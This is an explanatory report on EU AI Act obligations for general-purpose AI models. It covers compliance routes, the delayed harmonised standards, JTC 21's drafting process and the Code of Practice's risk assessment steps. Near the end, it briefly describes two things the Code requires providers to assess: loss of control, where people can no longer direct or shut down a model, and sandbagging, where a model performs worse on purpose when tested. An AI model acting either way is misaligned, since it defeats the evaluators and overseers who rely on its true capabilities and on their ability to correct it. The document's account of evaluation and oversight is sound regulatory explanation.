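# Technical standards, evaluation tools and external audits for EU general-purpose AI obligations

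## What must providers of general-purpose AI models do, and how can they show that they have done it?

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning applications such as a program that ranks job applicants. Its longest list of requirements applies to systems it classes as high-risk. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which companies build into many products. For example, the language model that produces a chatbot's answers is a general-purpose AI model, while the chatbot itself is an AI system.

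The duties in Chapter V fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the provider is based, even if the model is free. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company that never sells its model separately is also a provider if it builds the model into its own product for the market. A narrow exception covers purely internal uses, but not for the most advanced models. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance.

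In July 2026 Parliament and Council amended the Act through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment kept model providers' duties the same but changed the rules on codes of practice, so older commentary on those rules is out of date.

### The duties of every provider

Article 53 sets four main duties for providers, according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page. A provider must write technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own duties under the Act. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect the reservations rights holders use to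 keep their works out of text and data mining. Finally, it must publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Of these four, only the training summary has to be public. The test results stay in a file that the authorities can request, so outsiders usually cannot check whether a provider has documented its model properly.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties if they release the model under a free licence and publish its parameters (the numbers that training produces) and information on its architecture and use. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of training content. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk.

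### Who counts as a provider, and of what

"A wide range of tasks" is a loose test, and the Commission added a computing threshold to it in guidelines of July 2025. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps on decimal numbers) and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is only indicative. A large model that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, however much computation its training took.

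The higher tier begins at 10^25 operations, a hundred times as many. This figure stands in the Act itself. Under Article 51, a model belongs to the tier if it has "high impact capabilities", and above 10^25 operations the law presumes that it has them. For the usual kind of language model, a common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, comes to 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the line.

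A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model in the example, that means more than 4 × 10^24 operations, far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. A company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it should instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which is 10^25 operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 10^23 if it does not. A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model without systemic risk has duties under Article 53 only for the modification.

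According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, the aim is to let the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burden. The Commission adds that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission will base its own enforcement on them.

### The duties for models with systemic risk

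The Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page, covers risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models. These risks must significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and be able to spread at scale. A provider whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It may argue at the same time that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

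Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have four duties under Article 55 in addition to those in Article 53. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from developing, selling or using the model. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the machines it runs on.

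Article 55(1)(a) requires the provider to evaluate the model "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as reprinted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. No European harmonised protocol for evaluating these models existed when the duty took effect in August 2025, although the lawmakers wrote as though such protocols were available. Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act* describes specifications for documentation, evaluation and risk management as work that the Commission still intends to do with the standards bodies.

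Better funding for standards would not remove the tension between requiring protocols to be standardised and requiring them to reflect the state of the art. A protocol becomes standardised once many parties have agreed on it, which takes time, while the state of the art in testing advanced models changes within months. The Act does not define "standardised protocols", so it is unclear whether a test that several laboratories happen to share would qualify. Annex XI, which lists what the documentation must contain, is more flexible because it lets a provider describe evaluations that follow public protocols or, failing that, other methods.

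Article 51 has the same gap. High-impact capabilities are supposed to be assessed using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but the compute threshold is used as a proxy for that measurement. Training compute is easy to calculate but only loosely related to what a model can do.

### Standards, evaluations and audits

Three different kinds of instrument could fill these gaps, and writing on the Act often runs them together.

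A standard is an agreed document that describes how to do something. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is an international standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work. A company can follow it without learning anything about what a particular model can do.

An evaluation is a test of a model. For example, testers might give a model access to a simulated company network, ask it to break in, and then record how far it gets. The result describes how that model performed under those conditions at that time.

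An audit is an outside examination of a company against stated criteria. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to have independent auditors check every year whether they have met their duties under it. An auditor of a model provider could ask whether the network test used the same version of the model that the company later sold, and whether anyone acted on the result.

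A standard can prescribe how to run an evaluation, and an auditor can check whether the provider followed the standard. Article 55 makes evaluation compulsory. Following a standard is voluntary but brings a legal benefit, and Chapter V does not require providers to commission an audit.

### Four ways to show compliance

Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), providers in both tiers can show compliance through a harmonised standard, a code of practice or other adequate means. Article 41 adds common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission itself adopts when there is no suitable standard.

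| Route | Basis in the Act | Legal effect | Open to model providers in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | Articles 40(1), 53(4), 55(2) | Presumption of conformity, for the duties it covers | No, none exists for models |
| Common specification | Article 41(3) | Presumption of conformity, for the duties it covers | No, none exists for models |
| Code of practice | Articles 53(4), 55(2), 56 | A means of demonstrating compliance, without a presumption | Yes |
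| Alternative adequate means | Articles 53(4), 55(2) | Whatever the Commission concludes from the provider's evidence | Yes |

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on standards describes a presumption of conformity as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, which must then disprove conformity. Without the presumption, a provider has to show that it conforms.

Under Article 40(1), reprinted in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the presumption of conformity arises only once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and it covers only the requirements that the standard covers. A future standard on model evaluation would help a provider with Article 55(1)(a), but the provider would still have to prove that its cybersecurity was adequate. ISO/IEC 42001 creates no presumption. The Commission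 found that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires for high-risk systems, and it asked the European standards bodies for a new standard.

Common specifications also carry the presumption, as the European Commission's *Article 41* page shows. The Commission's FAQ calls it "unique to harmonised standards", which is right as a contrast with codes of practice, the point at issue there, but too narrow as a general statement. The Commission can write common specifications only if it has asked the standards bodies for a harmonised standard and they have refused, missed the deadline, delivered something that departs from the request or dealt insufficiently with fundamental rights. There must also be no published reference to a suitable standard, and none expected within a reasonable period. A provider that departs from a common specification must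 justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

Following the Code of Practice, the voluntary code for general-purpose AI models published in July 2025, does not give a provider a presumption of conformity with the Act, although some papers say it does. Recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus (Council of the European Union, 2026) states that such codes "have limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity". The Code's opening pages also state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A Signatory, meaning a provider that has signed all or part of the Code, can therefore keep every commitment and still be in breach of the Act.

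Signing still has practical value. The Commission has said it will focus its supervision of Signatories on whether they adhere to the Code, and that other providers may receive more requests for information.

Part of the confusion comes from the Act's wording. Until July 2026, Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" within the Union, a phrase that suggested more than it meant. The Omnibus deleted that power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes its view of the code's adequacy; it had already judged the Code of Practice adequate in August 2025. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refer to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. The sensible reading, given in Recital 41, is that providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as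 adequate. The recital cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, but the lawmakers must have meant Article 55(2).

The AI Act also leaves unclear how long providers can rely on the Code. They may rely on a code "until a harmonised standard is published", but the standards bodies publish a standard before the Commission reviews it and any reference appears in the Official Journal. On a literal reading, a provider could lose the right to rely on the Code when the standard is published and gain the presumption of conformity only when the reference appears. A court would probably avoid that result, but the text does not rule it out.

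A provider that has not signed the Code must instead show "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The Act does not list such means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis, in which the provider compares its own measures with those in the Code, so the Code is the benchmark for non-signatories too.

### No certificate before sale

For many regulated products in the EU, from lifts to medical devices, an accredited outside body must examine the product or the manufacturer's quality system before the product can go on sale. The Act applies this method to some AI systems and calls the accredited organisations notified bodies. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that their role is narrow. The Act defines conformity assessment as a process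 for high-risk AI systems. The resulting certificates, which last four or five years at most, and the CE marking, which shows buyers that a product meets EU rules, are also for high-risk systems. Even then, many providers of these systems may do the assessment themselves.

Nothing comparable exists for models. A provider of a model with systemic risk notifies the Commission, does its own evaluation and documentation, and needs nobody's approval to launch. The Omnibus added a category for notified bodies that covers generative AI systems, including those built on general-purpose models, but a certificate in that category would not cover the model inside the finished system.

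The AI Office therefore usually asks whether a provider has complied only once the model is on the market. This makes the quality of the provider's own evidence matter more than it would if models had to be certified beforehand.

### The calendar

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), that year was meant for providers to work with the AI Office on meeting the rules. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, took effect on 2 August 2026.

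In the Omnibus, lawmakers postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems by a year or more, to December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. One reason they gave was the late arrival of standards, common specifications and other guidance. Model providers had no harmonised standard either, but the dates for their obligations did not change. The Code probably explains the difference, because it gave providers an agreed text to work from, though without the legal protection of a harmonised standard.

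Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply. For example, a provider that released one model in July 2025 and its successor that September has had to comply for the newer model since its release, but has until August 2027 for the older one.

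## Why is there no harmonised standard for these models, and when could there be one?

A harmonised standard begins with a request from the European Commission, and its request for the AI Act concerns high-risk systems. In late 2025, the Commission planned to see how the Code of Practice worked before requesting standards for general-purpose models. Judging by how long the high-risk standards have taken, even a request made now would be unlikely to produce a finished standard before 2030.

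### From request to Official Journal

CEN, CENELEC (for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications) are the three private organisations that write Europe's official standards. CEN and CENELEC write the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21, which they set up in June 2021. *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022) divides the procedure into six steps.

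A harmonised standard starts with a standardisation request from the Commission, which lists the parts of the law to cover and sets a delivery date. The Commission drafts the request with the standards bodies and other interested groups, and representatives of the EU governments must approve it. The standards bodies may refuse a request but usually accept, even when they doubt that they can deliver on time.

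Experts in the committee's working groups then write a draft. They build on international standards where they can, partly because world trade rules stop countries from using standards to keep out imports. A draft goes forward when the experts reach a consensus, which need not be unanimous.

In the third step, the public enquiry, the national standards bodies collect comments in their own countries and vote on the draft. JTC 21's draft on the skills of AI ethicists, for example, was open for comment for twelve weeks. The comments often conflict, so the working group has to find a compromise or reject some of them. It may also cut a disputed passage, and the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission asked for.

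The national bodies then hold a formal vote on the text, which can go back for redrafting if they reject it. If they accept it, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually for sale. An annex shows which clause of the standard covers which requirement of the law. The Commission then assesses whether the standard satisfies the request and the Act. If it does, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal, which triggers the presumption of conformity.

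EN 18286, a standard on quality management for providers of high-risk systems, gives an idea of how long this takes.

| Step | Who acts | Progress of EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission | First draft in May 2022, adopted in May 2023 |
| Drafting | JTC 21 experts | Text agreed in October 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | Closed on 22 January 2026 |
| Vote and publication | National standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC | Adopted on 12 July 2026 |
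| Assessment and citation | Commission | No AI Act standard cited by February 2026 |

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) gives the adoption date, which is a little over three years after the request. Drafting took up most of that time.

In February 2026 the European Commission confirmed that it had not yet cited any standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal. EN 18286 was adopted five months later, but adoption did not give it legal effect, so a company that wants to rely on it needs to check whether the Commission has since published the reference. Publication would benefit providers of high-risk systems, not model providers, because EN 18286 supports Article 17, which does not apply to models.

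### Who sits on JTC 21

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They come from large and small companies, universities, public authorities and civil society. Most experts join through their national standards body, whose committees typically charge a fee. CEN and CENELEC do not pay the experts or cover their travel, which favours organisations that can spare staff time.

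EU law gives four organisations a dedicated role in setting standards: Small Business Standards, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for the environment and ETUC for workers. The EU helps to fund them, giving ANEC, for example, an average of €1.37 million a year for its work on all kinds of standards. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, while ECOS seems mainly to follow the AI work without being closely involved.

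Seven Commission officials also take part as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is carried out. They explain the law to the experts and point out passages that the Commission would later have to reject, but they do not vote or draft. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

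### A request for high-risk systems

In its request of May 2023 (M/593), amended in 2025 (M/613), the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. All ten come from the Act's rules for high-risk systems. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's research centre, states that the request excludes the obligations for general-purpose models.

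The original request omitted general-purpose models because the Commission began drafting it in 2022 from its 2021 proposal for the Act. Parliament and Council added the chapter on these models later, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) recounts. That chapter was already law when the Commission amended the request in 2025, so the Commission chose to leave the models out of the amended version.

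General-purpose models still matter indirectly to the high-risk standards, because the JRC wants those standards to work for any high-risk system, including one with a general-purpose model inside it. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model could follow the standards for the tool as a whole, but this would not give the model's provider a presumption of conformity.

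### Missed deadlines and exceptional measures

CEN and CENELEC missed the 30 April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards, and the amended request gave them until August 2026. A JTC 21 presentation, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), attributes the delay to the technical difficulty of the work, the time needed for consensus and the arrival of many experts who had never written a standard. The JRC had already noted that participants struggled to agree even on which documents to write and what each should cover.

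On 30 September 2025 the technical board that oversees the standards programme stopped registering new AI projects unless they directly served the existing request, though it acknowledged that some of the proposed projects met a market need. The pause lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry and the working groups have dealt with the comments. Until then, companies that wanted to start a standard for general-purpose AI models in JTC 21 on their own initiative would have to wait.

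Two weeks later CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures intended to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes two main changes. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups gave final comments. If a draft received a positive vote at public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote.

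The second change weakens the enquiry. If a draft skips the formal vote, comments on it go into the next version of the standard. So if a consumer group finds a serious flaw during the enquiry, the flawed text could be published first and corrected later. Some JTC 21 experts objected to the measures, and the chair's plan for applying them took account of the experts' concerns.

The November 2025 ETUC newsletter shows uneven progress. The experts had agreed unanimously on the quality management text and had a cybersecurity draft almost ready for enquiry. They were still working through objections to the risk management standard and did not expect even working drafts on datasets and bias before December.

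### What a model provider could borrow

Some of this work is useful to model providers even without legal effect. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its compliance work, including how it monitors a product after sale, and model providers have to organise similar work. The cybersecurity standard could also be useful. The JRC expects it to draw partly on the ISO/IEC 27000 family of international information security standards, and many of their controls would apply equally to the machines that hold a model's parameters.

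The risk management standard fits less well. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, given the system's intended use. The provider of a hiring tool can list who will use it and what could go wrong. But a general-purpose model has no single intended use, and Article 55 requires its provider to assess harms that could spread across the EU, such as help with a large cyberattack. The high-risk standard does not include steps for testing for these harms.

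Accuracy and human oversight fit even less well, because both depend on the finished product. Setting an accuracy threshold for a model is of little use before anyone knows whether it will summarise contracts or grade essays, and the company that builds the product usually decides who oversees its output.

International committees are working on documents closer to what model providers need. According to ETUC, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, was preparing specifications on red teaming (adversarial testing), the quality of text-generating systems and risks in generative AI. These could help a provider design its tests, but none would bring a presumption of conformity by itself. The JRC points out that a document containing only guidance and recommendations cannot support that presumption, because it sets no checkable requirements.

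### Trying out the Code first

*EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, November 2025) reported that the Commission was in no hurry to start on standards for models. The Commission wanted to use the Code of Practice as a testing ground and base the standards on what it learned. According to Bertuzzi, this could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

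The experience with EN 18286, the quality management standard, suggests that 2030 is an optimistic date. CEN and CENELEC adopted it about 38 months after the request. If the Commission adopted a request for model standards in January 2027 and the work went equally fast, the standards bodies would finish in early 2030, and the Commission would still have to assess the result. The first request also took a year to go from draft to adoption. And the experts agreed unanimously on quality management, which is hard to imagine for the testing of dangerous capabilities.

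*EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that the Commission puts the average time for developing a standard at six years. Counted from January 2027, that would give a later date of 2033.

The Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman describes a request that still covered only high-risk systems. Neither that reply nor EUbusiness's account of the Commission's October 2026 plans for standardisation gives a timetable for models.

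### New dates for high-risk systems, old dates for models

The delays at JTC 21 had political consequences for the main high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By May 2025 the Commission was considering whether to "stop the clock" on parts of the Act, and in June Poland proposed a pause. A year later Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the Council gave its final approval at the end of June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

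The Omnibus postponed the date by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). The dates for models stayed the same.

A provider of a high-risk recruitment tool has nearly 17 months between the adoption of EN 18286 and the start of its duties. A model provider, by contrast, has had duties since August 2025 and, if Bertuzzi's estimate is right, will have been subject to them for more than four years before any standard exists.

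The postponement also does not guarantee that high-risk providers will have their standards in time. Raposo (2026), who considers the high-risk rules excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus changed little and only gave Brussels more time.

### Should the Commission wait?

The main argument for waiting is that the field changes quickly. The JRC observes that AI techniques often move from laboratories into products very quickly, and that existing international standards do not address many modern systems, including generative ones. If JTC 21 had fixed a method for testing models in 2023, a provider following it today would be using a test designed for much weaker models. The presumption of conformity would make this worse, because the AI Office would have to prove that a provider that had passed the outdated test did not comply.

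An outdated standard is also slow to remove. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. By then, companies will have built their procedures around the standard.

There is also a practical reason to wait, because JTC 21 has struggled to finish work on ten subjects and a second large request would probably need many of the same experts.

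However, the science may never settle. Drafting takes years, so a request made after the methods have matured would produce a standard long after providers needed it. Until a standard exists, even Signatories carry the burden of proof. Lawmakers also accepted missing standards as a reason to postpone the high-risk duties, which raises a question of equal treatment for providers of general-purpose models.

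Much depends on how specific a standard has to be. The JRC wants the high-risk standards to set out how a provider chooses suitable metrics and thresholds and what evidence it must keep. It does not expect them to prescribe one accuracy threshold for every system. A standard for general-purpose models written in the same way could require a provider to justify its choice of tests and record how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities, without naming particular benchmarks. Such a standard would go out of date more slowly, but a provider could follow every step, choose poor tests and still claim the presumption of conformity.

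The Commission could also split the work across several standards, since nothing requires a single standard to cover everything in Articles 53 and 55. Technical documentation, incident reporting and cybersecurity change more slowly than methods for testing capabilities, and other industries have long experience with all three. Fast-moving science is a good reason to delay a standard on evaluation, but a much weaker reason to delay standards on those three subjects.

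### Choices about rights behind closed doors

Some critics object to leaving such matters to standards bodies at all. Article 9 of the Act, for instance, requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable". Food safety experts can often turn that word into a number, such as a maximum amount of lead per kilogram. Pouget and colleagues doubt that AI experts can do the same, and they ask to whom the risk should be acceptable. A committee that answers this question decides, in effect, how much harm people must put up with. A standard for general-purpose AI models would raise the same question about systemic risk.

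*Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, drew on interviews with more than ten people involved in AI standards. It concluded that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei, IBM and Google were pushing for light standards, and that independent experts were outnumbered and short of money. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, told Euronews (2025) that the Commission's decision to hand public policymaking on AI to a private body was "deeply problematic".

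The available figures do not show whether industry dominates. The Commission has no official statistics on the experts' affiliations, but it cites a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. In it, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. That total does not give civil society's share separately, and "independents" may include consultants with industry clients. Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to disclose whom they represent.

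The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. In September 2025 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry by sending the Commission's president a letter titled *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She pointed out that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also cited two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016) the Court required the Commission to monitor the standards bodies' work in detail, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law.

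In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and check the final text, but it refused to apply the rulings to work in progress. It argued that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, so the public has no overriding interest in seeing minutes or working papers, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

The Commission also rejected the group's proposal to copy the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. It argued that applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude AI providers and their technical knowledge. This is a fair objection to banning conflicts of interest, but it does not explain why participants could not disclose their employers and clients. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the standards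 bodies' business model.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. In her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested several ways to do so.

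Closer control by the Commission could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation as a whole, which rests partly on its independence. Hennessy and Mügge reach this conclusion in *European standardization in flux*, which uses documents, observation and ten research interviews to study how the EU steers the bodies to which it delegates AI standards. They found that the Commission has strong tools for steering these bodies, and that it had intervened in AI standards to an exceptional degree, with officials joining working group discussions on fundamental rights.

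### The fallbacks

In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to write common specifications for the AI Act, although they seem the natural substitute for a missing standard. It said that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by the delays, and that it would reconsider common specifications if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its assessment.

Under Article 41, the Commission also cannot write common specifications for models until it has requested a harmonised standard for them. While it delays that request, both routes to a presumption of conformity remain closed.

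International standards already exist, but they were written for other purposes. The Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001 partly because the standard's basic concept of risk differs from the Act's. The JRC explains that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the Act protects the people whom AI may harm. A lender could manage its risk of losses on bad loans well and still discriminate against applicants. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an ISO or IEC text as a European standard, but the Commission would still have to find that it meets the Act's requirements before citing it.

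In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation, meant to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. According to EUbusiness, it would set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may fall back on common specifications. The Commission could also make more use of technical specifications from outside the official European bodies, and other standards organisations could contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. The proposal would also impose transparency duties on the standards bodies and give the public free access to standards developed under EU law.

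Model providers could benefit most from the plan to let interim documents support conformity while a full standard is being written. If the plan covered the AI Act, JTC 21 could issue a first text on incident reporting, for example, years before it agreed on how to evaluate models. The European Parliament and the Council still have to examine and adopt the proposal. Even at the new average of four years, a model standard requested in January 2027 would not be ready until 2031.

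## What does the Code of Practice require in place of a standard?

The Code of Practice gives Signatories a procedure for assessing and reducing systemic risk. It mostly lets each Signatory choose its own tests and decide how much risk to accept. In many places it requires methods that are at least "state of the art", so a Signatory's obligations change as the science of testing advances.

### Drafting and signatories

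Thirteen independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission. The number of commitments fell from 18 in the third draft, of March 2025, to 12 in the final version, and the number on safety and security fell from 16 to 10. The third draft contained no key performance indicators, meaning measurable targets for each commitment, and the European Commission (2025) warned when it published the draft not to expect any in the final Code.

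The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Three weeks later, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate. Digital Policy Alert notes that the Commission's opinion allowed for monitoring and later changes.

The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

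### A form for every provider

For a provider whose model poses no systemic risk, the most useful part of the Code is probably the Model Documentation Form in the Transparency chapter. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the form lets providers record the necessary information in one place. A small developer can fill it in instead of working out from the Act's annexes what to document for the authorities and for the companies that build on its model.

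The form does not cover the copyright policy, which has its own chapter in the Code, or the public summary of training content.

### From identifying risks to reporting them

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Its chairs and vice-chairs assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers, according to their statement reprinted in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure advanced models.

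A Signatory begins with a Safety and Security Framework, its general plan for managing its models' systemic risks. The plan covers how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable and which safeguards it would add as its models become more capable. The company must finalise the plan within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model and at least two weeks before launch, then review it at least once a year.

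Before launch, the Signatory also carries out a full assessment of the model. Suppose the model can write and run computer code.

The company first identifies the risks. It considers the broad types of harm in the Act's definition of systemic risk, such as harm to public health. Whatever it finds, it must always assess four specific risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model could make attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials easier or more harmful.
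- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could help attackers carry out large, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company then writes scenarios for each risk. For the coding model, one scenario might be that a criminal gang uses it to find flaws in hospital software and shuts down several hospitals.

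Next, the company analyses each risk. It gathers background information, such as records of past attacks on hospitals, and tests the model. Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed set of tasks can miss abilities that nobody expected. The company then works out how the harm could happen and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number.

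The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. In the hospital example, a lower tier might be finding known software flaws, and a higher one breaking into a defended network without human help. The company chooses and justifies the tiers itself. It must also leave a safety margin, for instance in case its tests underestimated the model's capabilities.

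The company may proceed only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Safeguards could include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers or limiting access to vetted users. The company must also protect the model's parameters against theft. It must plan for attackers including a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. These security commitments don't apply if anyone can download the parameters of a more capable model.

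Finally, the company submits a Model Report to the AI Office around the time of launch, monitors the model afterwards and reports serious incidents to the Office. If the model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the company must submit its first report within two days of learning of the model's involvement. For serious harm to a person's health, the limit is 15 days.

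### What makes an evaluation good enough

During development, a Signatory can use quick automated tests to decide when it needs to look more closely. The evaluations in the full assessment must meet the stricter conditions in Appendix 3. Appendix 3.1 requires these evaluations to have three qualities.

Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the setting in which the test took place. A model that saw the answers during training may score well without having the ability that the test is meant to measure. A small sample can mislead too. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is roughly

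margin ≈ 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A model that solves 6 of 10 tasks could have a true success rate between about 30% and 90%. If it solves 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to what the model would do outside the test. A model might break into a simulated network with no defenders but fail against a hospital network that a security team is monitoring. The Code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real one.

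Reproducibility means other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. For example, if a company reports a score but not how many attempts the model had, another team cannot repeat the test properly.

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. The company must try not to underestimate the model, including as a result of the model sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse because it is being tested. The company's elicitation must at least match the skill of the misusers in its own scenarios. If the hospital scenario involves a gang that can write its own attack tools and run the model for days, a test with one short prompt and no tools would not be enough. The test must also reflect expected use, so a company that plans to sell its model as a coding agent must test it with comparable tools.

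The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared these requirements with what eight developers reported about their models. Reported techniques included flexible limits on how much text a model could process in cyber tests, and "pass@5" scores, which count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The number of attempts can change the result considerably, since a model that succeeds in 20% of single attempts would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8^5).

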